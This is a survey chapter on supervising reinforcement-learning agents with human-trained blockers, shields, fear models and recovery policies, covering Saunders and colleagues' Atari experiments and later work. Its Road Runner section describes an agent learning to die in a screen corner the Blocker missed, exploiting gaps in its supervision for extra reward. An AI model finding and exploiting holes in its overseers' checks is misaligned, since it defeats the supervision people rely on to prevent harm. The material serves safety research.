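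Even when the sorting is right, penalties teach the agent to avoid what the supervisor blocks, which is the same as avoiding danger only if the supervisor blocks everything dangerous. In the lava grid, the agent would learn to avoid danger either way, because a dangerous step that the program failed to block would still bring a penalty of 200. Where the environment's own reward favours the dangerous action, the agent gains from any gap it finds in the supervision. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner found gaps in the classifier that had taken over from the human.

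## Training a classifier to block catastrophic actions

A deep reinforcement learning agent can need 100 million frames to learn an Atari game, far more than a person can watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had a person supervise the agent for a few hours and recorded each decision to block or allow an action. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions for the rest of training. They argue that hand-written rules would not work because accidents in complex settings take too many forms.

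### From the mentor's decisions to the Blocker's

At each time step, the mentor sees the current state s and the action a that the agent proposes. The mentor lets acceptable actions through. If the action would be catastrophic, the mentor sends a safe action a* to the environment instead. The environment returns a reward for a*, but the mentor replaces it with a penalty r* before it reaches the agent. The agent learns that proposing the catastrophic action leads to a penalty, without ever experiencing the catastrophe.

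Each step also adds an example to a data set. The example contains the state, the proposed action and a label that records whether the mentor blocked the action. Because the mentor judges actions before they happen, the data set can gain many examples of catastrophic actions without a catastrophe occurring.

The mentor oversees the agent until a Blocker trained on these examples predicts the mentor's decisions well on examples held back from training. The Blocker then takes over from the mentor, blocking actions and penalizing the agent. It stays in place permanently because an agent that is still exploring or learning may return to a dangerous action at any time.

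Like Abel and colleagues' protocol programs, the Blocker is separate from the agent and works with any learning algorithm. A team trying several algorithms on one task therefore needs the mentor only once, as long as the Blocker also works on agents it was not trained on.

The held-out test draws on the same hours of play as the training examples, when the agent was still a beginner. As the agent improves, it reaches new states and tries new actions (distribution shift), and the test cannot measure how well the Blocker will handle them. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the mentor back for further rounds of labelling when this shift occurs, but the scheme they tested had only one round.

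### Setting the threshold and replacing the action

The Blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. It takes the game screen and the proposed action as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold, the Blocker blocks the action. A low threshold produces false alarms, in which the Blocker stops safe actions, while a high one produces misses, in which it lets catastrophic actions through.

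Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses and accepted false alarms in exchange. They recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. This procedure doesn't guarantee an acceptable miss rate, because it stops based on whether the agent is learning. Many thresholds will work if the network separates safe actions from catastrophic ones cleanly, but if it separates them poorly, the agent may only be able to learn at a threshold that lets catastrophes through.

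False alarms matter because catastrophic actions are rare. Suppose an agent attempts one catastrophe in every 100,000 steps and the Blocker wrongly stops 1 per cent of safe actions. Over 100 million steps, it will stop about 1,000 catastrophic actions and a million safe ones. Each false alarm also penalises the agent, so it learns to avoid safe actions.

In the full scheme, the Blocker would also learn from the mentor which safe action to substitute. Saunders and colleagues simplified this in two ways. With fixed replacement, a person chooses the substitute in advance. In Pong it was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot. With action pruning, which they used in Road Runner, the agent takes the penalty and has to choose again, as in Abel and colleagues' program. The Blocker never stops the action it rates least dangerous, so that the agent always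 has a move. This means that the agent will still take a catastrophic action in a state where every action is catastrophic.

Later work usually calls such a device a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module, built from formal proofs or data, that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It also advises training the critic on the executed action, not only the proposed one.

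*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of recording corrected actions and found that the best choice depends on the shield. Recording the safe action helped when the shield moved the agent's choice to a nearby safe one. It impaired learning when the shield replaced the action outright, possibly because the agent's policy would rarely have picked the replacement. Adding a penalty for each correction gave the best results overall, and a failsafe replacement combined with a penalty was among the best methods tested. Saunders and colleagues had used nearly the same combination five years earlier.

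### Three games

Saunders and colleagues declared one outcome catastrophic in each of three Atari games. Saunders and Sastry acted as mentors for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | Learning algorithm | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
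| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | A3C | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

A3C is a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C, and Double DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Ordinary Pong gives agents no incentive to stay out of the forbidden zone, and the agents never became good enough at the other two games to learn the incentive to avoid catastrophes there.

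To test whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. The penalty exceeded the most an agent could earn in an episode by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so a catastrophe could never be worth the penalty. They could not make the penalty this large in Space Invaders because their version of the algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the comparison is weaker there.

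The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also learned more slowly than the agents with a Blocker and ended with lower scores. As in Abel and colleagues' Catcher experiment, blocking did not seem to disrupt learning.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the Pong Blocker, trained on one A3C agent, would work on others. They tried A3C agents with different networks and settings, a Double DQN agent, and an A3C agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game.

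The agent trained to seek the zone is the hardest of these tests, because it would have tried to enter repeatedly. But Pong offers little variety, since whether an action is catastrophic depends on how close the paddle is to a fixed line, and there are few unfamiliar ways to cross it. A very small network, with two convolutional layers of four filters each and two further layers of ten units, was enough to learn the rule. The result shows that a Blocker can keep stopping an agent that repeatedly attempts a catastrophe this simple, but it doesn't show how well a Blocker would work when catastrophes are more varied.

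### Catastrophic forgetting

The penalised agents kept failing even though they had received the penalty many times and it was large enough to outweigh any gain. One possible reason is that A3C samples its actions at random from its policy, so it occasionally takes one with a low rating. The other is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier as they train on new data.

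To distinguish between these explanations in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was active. The normal rate was about one attempt per 100,000 frames, or roughly one per 100 episodes. They then switched off the randomness, the learning, or both.

| How the agent picks actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
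|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the top-rated action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, according to its policy | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-rated action | No | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness raised the rate more than sixfold while learning continued, which suggests that chance was not the cause. The rate fell only when learning stopped. The agent's network was also unstable long after the agent had mastered Pong, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. These swings may explain the rise, because an agent that always takes its top-rated action will attempt a catastrophe whenever a swing gives the catastrophic action the highest rating.

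Swings like these are common in deep reinforcement learning. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) observed that in value-based methods such as DQN, a few updates can change the preferred action in a large fraction of states. A3C is not value-based, so their finding supports the explanation only by analogy.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how forgetting can make an agent unsafe. An agent that keeps its values in a table never forgets a catastrophe, because updates for other states don't change that entry. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the replay buffer, the store of recent experience from which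 it learns. Updates for other states can then raise the network's value estimate for the catastrophic state. The agent eventually causes the catastrophe again, relearns to avoid it, and later forgets again. A larger penalty does not break this cycle, because the penalty disappears from the training data when the examples do.

The simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn. The reward equals the player's position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off. A good player climbs and turns back shortly before the edge. DQN learns this quickly, but with more training its policy collapses into always moving right, because the reward rises in that direction everywhere except at the edge.

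Lipton and colleagues trained a separate network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. They kept its dangerous examples permanently and drew half of each of its training batches from them. The agent's update subtracts a multiple of the estimated probability from the value of entering a state. On Adventure Seeker, agents with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophic experiences more often without the fear model did not improve on DQN.

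The fear model and the Blocker both store what they have learned about danger outside the policy, where further training of the agent cannot erase it. But the fear model learns from catastrophes that have already happened, and it doesn't block actions. It only makes danger less attractive to the agent, which was not always enough. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary agents but died about as often. The Blocker intercepts actions, and Saunders and colleagues point out that it cannot forget, because nobody changes it after the mentor leaves. For the same reason, it cannot learn about dangers that first appear later.

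Forgetting remains a problem for newer methods. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks, with a penalty for tipping over a coffee mug. Although the rule about the mug never changed, CPO, an algorithm designed to satisfy such constraints, broke it more often just after a switch between tasks, even when it had already trained on the new task. Their own method, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, avoided these increases but completed only 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO.

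A Blocker can also hide the fact that an agent has forgotten how to act safely. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, make this criticism of runtime blocking in general. They trained agents to cross a small frozen lake without falling into its holes, then retrained them on a second lake with the holes in other places. Back on the first lake, the agents still chose safely in 88 per cent of the states where a wrong step was possible, but only 10 per cent of their crossings were safe, since one bad choice on the usual route is enough to cause a fall. A perfect Blocker would have prevented every fall, so nobody would have noticed the forgetting, which is a reason to record attempted catastrophes as well as actual ones.

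Anisimov and colleagues instead calculate a region of network parameters within which every policy is provably safe on the old task, and pull each update back into that region. Their agents kept a perfect record on the first lake and still learned the second. The proof requires a finite set of states, an initially safe policy, and a rule that identifies every unsafe action. People usually don't have such a rule for tasks that need a mentor.

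In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that the agent should eventually stop proposing blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this for an agent that has stopped learning and always takes its top-rated action. If the agent continues to learn, the results support the paper's stricter rule that the Blocker must stay in place.

### The Road Runner failure

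In Road Runner, a bird collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. On Level 1 the bird can escape simply by running away. But an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on the difficult Level 2. Deep reinforcement learning agents often discover this trick, known as the Score Exploit. The agent can therefore earn more reward by causing a catastrophe, whereas in Pong it gained nothing by entering the forbidden zone.

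An early Blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, and at first the death rate stayed low apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. An even earlier Blocker had failed at different positions.

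Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent doesn't need to know that a Blocker exists. If it stumbles on a death that the Blocker misses, it gets the extra points without a penalty, and the learning algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern, in which a designer penalises one unwanted behaviour and the best remaining option is often a very similar behaviour that the penalty does not cover.

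Saunders and colleagues looked for mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, partly by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate then fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The mentor's own errors probably caused a good part of the failure, though the paper does not give the number of wrong labels or describe them. The researchers suspected that the Blocker missed the corner because it looked so different from the rest of the screen, but if that had been the only problem, correcting the labels on old frames should not have helped so much. A mentor who is tired or briefly distracted can cause harm long after leaving, because the Blocker learns the mentor's mistakes too.

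Even the improved Blocker let through one death per 10,000 frames, or 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames. That is a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate, which is a large improvement in a game but a failure when the outcome must never happen. Saunders and colleagues call their overall results mixed. The short version they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2018 covers only the two successes, Pong and Space Invaders, and omits Road Runner.

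### How much human time the labels take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the mentor's working time C with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time the mentor needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

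Two of these figures were low for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. The Blocker needed only 120 examples because the forbidden zone is a simple concept, and ρ was only 166 because the untrained agent constantly moved towards the zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. A safer agent thus makes the Blocker harder to train, because examples take longer to collect. If an agent behaved this well from the start, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

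Saunders and colleagues ran into this difficulty in Space Invaders. The agent begins each episode on the left of the screen. When the mentor blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It then went many episodes without moving under the other two barriers, so the Blocker had no examples of shots at them. They estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. This is harmless in a game, but someone training a physical robot may not want to place it next to the danger.

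Other games would need far more human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with ledges in many rooms, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room from which it can fall. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all of these frames would take a year or more. Even at the human limit of 0.1 seconds per frame, it would take about 2,800 hours.

The conference version estimates how much labour the Blocker saved in Space Invaders. The mentors labelled about 40,000 frames in 4 hours, and the agent took 5 million frames to reach its final level. The paper gives 125 hours as the time needed to watch all 5 million, but at 10,000 frames an hour it would be 500. The figures would agree if the 5 million were screen frames and the 40,000 were decisions by the agent, which chose an action only once every four frames. Either way, the Blocker saved more than 95 per cent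 of the labour.

### Proposals for reducing the labour

Changing any term in the formula could save time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N. A mentor who explains what makes an action catastrophic, instead of only marking it, might also lower N, though each label would then take longer.

Saunders and colleagues suggest lowering ρ with agents that look for catastrophes early in training, while the mentor can block them, or that first learn to find catastrophes in a simulator. This reverses the usual aim of safe exploration and makes safety in the first hours depend entirely on the mentor's attention. Agents that learn from less data would have a mixed effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, they would reach all the rooms sooner, but they would also learn to avoid the ledges sooner, which raises ρ.

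A mentor could also stop supervising during safe stretches. In Montezuma's Revenge, the mentor could rest while the agent moves around familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. This would require a program that reliably recognises new situations, because the mentor would not be there to block any novel catastrophe the program missed. If the environment can be paused, the program can hold a doubtful action until the mentor has time to judge it. Saunders and colleagues also list model-based agents as a possible remedy.

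The experiments don't directly test any of these proposals, though the changed starting positions in Space Invaders come closest. In the 2020 interview, Saunders says he would prefer methods that don't need a human to watch and intervene effectively, such as a Blocker trained before the agent starts or an agent that asks for feedback only in novel situations. He thinks a more lasting lesson may be that people often find it easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

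### What a small miss rate adds up to

A Blocker that misses very few attempts may still let a catastrophe through if the agent trains for long enough. The calculation below uses Saunders and colleagues' rate for the trained Pong agent, but is not from their work. It assumes that misses are independent and that every attempt has the same chance of getting past the Blocker.

If an agent attempts a catastrophic action once per 100,000 frames, it makes 1,000 attempts in 100 million frames. If the Blocker misses 0.1 per cent of attempts, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

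It is also hard to show that a Blocker is this good. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below m, a tester must see no misses in enough attempts to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, that takes about 3,000 attempts.

| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of none | Attempts without a miss needed to show a lower rate |
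|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 30,000 |

The Pong Blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophic actions. Even if it had recognised every one of 120 new examples, its miss rate could still have been as high as about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, it would let through about 25 of every 1,000 catastrophic actions the agent attempted.

Testing can therefore take much more of a mentor's time than training. If each observation takes 0.8 seconds, a mentor would need 111 hours to collect 3,000 attempted catastrophes from a beginner at Pong, which attempts one every 166 observations. A trained agent attempts one every 100,000 observations, so collecting 3,000 would take more than seven years. If an agent attempted a catastrophe at every step, it would take 40 minutes.

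*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that standard testing is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends searching for failures deliberately. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) considers the same problem for programs that write text, where people can check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions afterwards. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, it suggests measuring how often the program fails on examples designed to make it fail, and how much effort it takes to find a new failure. These measures can expose a weak Blocker quickly, but they do not give the probability of a catastrophe in ordinary training.

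The assumption of independence is too optimistic for a Blocker that supervises an adapting agent. In Road Runner, a death that got past the Blocker earned extra points, so the agent kept going back to the same corner and dying there. After the first rewarded miss, the relevant figure is the miss rate in that corner, which may be close to 100 per cent, and the average over earlier attempts is of little use. Passing a test of 3,000 attempts has the same limitation, because the attempts come from the agent as it was at the time. A test of the first Road Runner Blocker during the early millions of frames would have measured a low death rate because the agent had not yet tried the corner.

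## Detectors that look further ahead or recover control

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker classified one action at a time, which is enough only if the agent can still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. It also needed many attempted catastrophes as training examples, and it could not guide the agent out of a state in which every action was bad. Later systems predict further ahead, learn from imagined accidents, or hand control to a second policy. Some were built to prevent accidents and others mainly to speed up training.

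### Braking distance

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built two versions of a game in which a puck must reach a target without touching a block in the middle. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step in both. In the first version, it can stop within one step. In the second, its speed can change by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes 13 steps and about 0.15 units. At that speed, a Blocker that looks one step ahead detects the block only when the puck is 0.025 units away, which is too late for any action to prevent the collision.

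In their method, a person labels only contact with the obstacle as unsafe, and never has to judge whether the puck could still stop. Four Blockers learn from these labels, and four networks called dynamics models learn from the agent's experience to predict the next state. Before each action, the dynamics models predict where the agent's current policy would take it over the next few steps, and the Blockers rate every predicted step. If the highest average rating exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over. It uses the dynamics models to compare many action sequences and executes the first action of the best one. The check then runs again.

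Xu and colleagues predicted ten steps ahead for the slow-braking puck and one step ahead for the other. At top speed, ten steps cover 0.25 units, well over the braking distance. This fits their finding that longer predictions hardly reduced catastrophes any further. The prediction follows the agent's own policy, so the planner doesn't intervene if the agent is heading for the block but will turn away in time.

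They tested the method on the two puck games, a two-jointed arm and two courses for a four-legged walker, with five runs of each. It came close to zero catastrophes in both puck games. They also ran a version of Saunders and colleagues' method with the same Blockers and planner but without the look-ahead. That version prevented catastrophes in the game where the puck could stop at once, but not reliably in the other four tasks. The paper plots the counts as curves and does not list totals. The two methods also differed in their penalties and in how the agent explored, so looking ahead may not account for the whole difference.

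The standard algorithms PPO and DDPG had fewer catastrophes than some better learners because they stayed near the starting point. On one walking course, PPO's catastrophe count rose sharply once the walker could reach the obstacle.

The agents with look-ahead also learned faster than the others in several tasks. In the game with the quick-stopping puck, where both methods ran the same safety check, Xu and colleagues attribute the faster learning to a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states that the Blockers classify as safe. This speedup has no direct bearing on accidents.

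Three features of the design leave gaps in the protection. The algorithm begins with 100,000 random steps to train the dynamics models, without any safety check. Someone has to choose how far ahead to predict for each task, which requires knowing roughly how long the agent takes to stop. The threshold is very high, at 0.96 or 0.99, and applies to an average across the models. If three of the four dynamics models predict a collision and the fourth predicts a narrow miss, the average is about 0.75 and the agent goes ahead. A program that acted on the most pessimistic model would stop the agent, but it would also raise more false alarms.

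One of their tests included agents that received no penalty when a Blocker stopped their actions. A puck that ignored the block would hit it on about a quarter of its trips and average 50 points, given 100 for reaching the target and −100 for a collision. The unpenalized agents scored above 50 because the Blockers missed some collisions and the agents learned from those. Their results varied widely from run to run, and they never settled on the best policy.

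### Planning with a learned model

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) also combines a dynamics model with a human-trained Blocker, but this Blocker evaluates only the next action. To look ahead, a planner generates random action sequences, scores them with the dynamics model, and executes the first action of the best sequence. After 50 episodes of random exploration and 150 with the planner, the planner's successful runs serve as the starting point for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, which trains for another 1,000 episodes.

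A person blocks dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, then a Blocker trained on those decisions takes over. When it blocks an action, the agent has to choose another. The table gives the number of catastrophes during 1,200 episodes of training in two small grid worlds, one with fire and one with water.

| Training method | Grid with fire | Island with water |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | 162 | 188 |
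| Policy gradient with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

On the island, the Blocker alone reduced accidents by only 16 per cent, while starting with the planner reduced them by 47 per cent. An agent that begins with successful runs attempts fewer catastrophic actions, so the Blocker has fewer to stop. The planner also sped up learning, and only the agents that began with it reached the maximum reward.

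Prakash and colleagues report that the Blocker also improved when it learned from the planner's behaviour, and they emphasise its recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches. But in their figures, averaged over four sizes of training set, recall was about the same with the planner's data (98 per cent) as without it (98.5 per cent). Precision, the share of blocked actions that really were dangerous, rose from about 63 to 83 per cent with the planner's data, so there were fewer false alarms.

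The Blocker they used on the island had caught every dangerous action in its held-out test, but 22 catastrophes still happened. Some may have happened in the first episodes, when a person was blocking. Any later ones came from dangerous actions the Blocker missed, though it had missed none in the test and the agent had only four possible moves.

### Fear as a change to the reward

Lipton and colleagues' fear model, which penalises danger but blocks nothing, looks several steps ahead without a dynamics model. Whenever the agent causes a catastrophe, the program labels the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The number k is called the fear radius. If F(s) is the probability of danger that the model learns to assign to state s, then, leaving discounting aside, the value towards which Q-learning moves its estimate becomes

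r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. Nothing has to cross a threshold, since every update includes some fear.

The fear radius raises the same problem as the puck's braking distance. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. In some runs the agent survived millions of steps, while in others it failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five steps before a failure, when the cart could no longer save the pole. They settled on a radius of 20 steps.

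They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then training with an accurate fear model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε. If ε is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step with the λ of 0.5 used for the Atari games, but could be up to 0.4 with the λ of 40 used on a toy problem. The theorem concerns the finished policy and doesn't limit the number of accidents during training.

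The fear model's effect on accidents varied between games. On Asteroids, agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary DQN agents and, unlike on Seaquest, also had fewer accidents. The largest difference was on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. DQN scored no points in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model quickly learned to cross. Here the fear model mainly sped up learning, because its penalty gave the agent something to learn from before its first successful crossing.

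Saunders and colleagues' Pong Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The fear model learns only from real catastrophes, so with a radius of 5 it would need 24 accidents to collect that many dangerous states. A human mentor avoids those accidents but has to wait for the agent to attempt something catastrophic. Xu and colleagues shortened the wait by hiding the penalty for collisions from the agent and by sometimes starting it beside the obstacle. Both measures make the agent more dangerous while it is being watched. Their labelling took three to five hours per task.

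### Labelling accidents that never happen

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that lets a person judge imagined behaviour without waiting for a real attempt. A dynamics model generates possible runs through the environment, the person scores them, and a reward model learns to predict the scores. The agent enters the real environment only after this training, and uses both models to plan. The original tests used simple two-dimensional tasks, simulated feedback, and a dynamics model trained on random exploration, which could itself be unsafe.

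Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced all of this with data from people. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person and must collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall, which produced about 10 million frames for the dynamics model. Contractors then watched short clips generated by that model and drew a curve for each, rating how good or bad every moment was, with negative values wherever the agent came close to the edge. The 700 curves took ten hours.

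The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. For the other 200, the program searched for action sequences that the reward model scored especially high or low. If a clip has a high predicted reward but shows the agent near the edge, the reward model has made a mistake, and the contractor's curve corrects it. The Road Runner agent found such mistakes by chance and kept exploiting them during training, whereas this program searches for them in imagined action sequences.

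In the real arena, the agent compares 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, carries out the first 50 actions of the best one and plans again. The reward model gives low scores to routes along the edge, so the method uses no separate detector to trigger interventions. Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2, a standard model-free agent that received a penalty of 1 for each fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of 5 and 10, but R2D2 failed to learn the task with them.

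Contractors caused most of the remaining falls during the exploration phase. When the researchers deleted every run that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the agent's safety did not change significantly, so the method does not need real falls to learn. They suggest paying contractors to be more careful. That would work in a video game, but exploring close to a real cliff would put the person or the equipment at risk before the agent even starts acting.

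The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average. Its training took 170 hours of human time, compared with 4.5 hours for all three Atari games in Saunders and colleagues' study. The method also depends on a person recognising danger in a generated video. A hazard missing from the dynamics model's training data will not appear in the clips, so nobody can mark it as dangerous.

A detector may also have learned from too few environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a limited number of environments and tested them on new ones. In simple grid worlds, agents that had performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training environments still caused catastrophes in unfamiliar ones. Adding a classifier for dangerous actions or averaging several Q-networks reduced these catastrophes but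 did not eliminate them. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, similar changes did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Disagreement between the networks did help predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, so a program could use it to call for a human. These results concern accidents in new environments after training. A Blocker faces the same situation when an agent moves somewhere its mentor never watched it.

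### A policy that leads back to safety

Refusing an action helps only if a better one is available. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning Without a Simulator*, trained an agent to steer a car in a racing game from screen images. One network imitated a human driver, and another learned from human labels to tell safe states from unsafe ones. When the second network classified a state as unsafe, the imitating network steered until the danger had passed. The detector therefore only has to recognise that the car is in trouble, and the fallback policy supplies the whole sequence of corrections. This protects the car only in situations that the imitating network can handle. Its training data probably include drifting towards the verge but may not include a spin at full speed.

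Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate recovery policy to lower the risk of an accident. Before the main training begins, a network called a safety critic learns from recorded accidents to estimate how likely an action is to cause an accident later. When the estimate for the agent's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. As with the fear model, somebody has to supply real examples of failure, though these can come from a controlled setting or from earlier work.

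Thananjeyan and colleagues compare methods partly by the ratio of task successes to safety violations. An agent that succeeds twice as often with the same number of violations doubles its ratio, so a high ratio can reflect faster learning as much as greater safety. When violations are catastrophic, their number matters more than the ratio.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes the original form of shielding, which starts from a formal specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm uses these to compute the set of states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield blocks any action that might leave this set. Someone who knew the puck's top speed and braking power could use this method to calculate how much clearance it needs at every speed. The shield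 avoids both late detection and the lack of a way back, because it allows only actions after which a safe continuation exists. It also needs no accidents for training, because it does not learn what is dangerous.

The guarantee holds only if the specification covers every danger and the model covers everything the environment can do. A rule like "the puck must not enter this rectangle" is easy to write as a formula, but "do not hurt anyone in the kitchen" has no such formula. Rahtz and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as their reason for relying on people, who only have to recognise danger when they see it. A detector can learn from those judgements, but nobody can prove that it will catch the next danger.

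### Replacing the operator of a robot

HIL-SERL is a robot-training method in which a human operator decides when to take over. The operator spends much of the time helping a robot that is stuck but not in danger, and several systems from 2026 automate this work.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present AutoSERL, which replaces the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. The system compares the position of the robot's hand with a window that slides along the demonstrated path. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system steers it back to within 5 millimetres of that point, unless the point is behind the hand. Near the target object, if the hand makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps, the system moves it to a preset recovery point and replays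 the next part of the demonstration. A person still marks each attempt as a success or failure.

AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on six tasks, including inserting a plug and opening a drawer. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of them, and learning to hang up a spoon took 35 minutes instead of 70. Liu and colleagues did not count accidents. They argue that the rules prevent collisions because the demonstration kept a safe distance from obstacles, but this would not hold if somebody moved an obstacle into the path. When they switched off the recovery rule, the sliding window made training worse than no intervention, because it could lead the robot into positions from which it could not continue.

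AutoSERL also switches off all interventions for the rest of training once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them. This improves learning, since permanent help eventually made the policy worse on the drawer task. But the rule is wrong for preventing catastrophes, for the same reason that Saunders and colleagues never removed their Blocker.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a learned trigger. From recorded successes and failures, a network learns to estimate how far a task has progressed, as a value V between 0 and 1. The program compares each recent change in V with an expected rate of progress ε and adds up the shortfalls:

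R = (1 − V) Σ γⁱ [ε − ΔVᵢ],

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago and γ gives older changes less weight. When R becomes large enough, the program looks for a similar situation in its memory of past interventions, finds a good state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers towards it with a recovery policy.

This formula measures lack of progress. A robot arm that is moving quickly towards its goal has no shortfall, even if someone's hand is in the way. The factor 1 − V also makes the trigger less sensitive as the task nears completion. Deng and colleagues set out to detect runs that "are not unsafe yet fail to progress", and they leave rare and unsafe failures to human supervision.

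Their follow-up system, UniIntervene++, learns its trigger while the robot trains. A scheduler chooses between the robot's policy, a controller that returns to a demonstrated path, and a program that chains prepared movements such as gripping and holding. The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus a small penalty for using help and for taking long. Once the chosen controller has finished, the scheduler chooses again, which is how the robot's policy regains control. To keep the scheduler from relying on help forever, the system regularly makes the robot work alone for a while. These periods become longer if the robot keeps up with the demonstration, and shorter if it strays too far or a person has to step in for safety.

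The researchers compared four systems on the same five tasks with one robot arm. They measured success after training and the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot.

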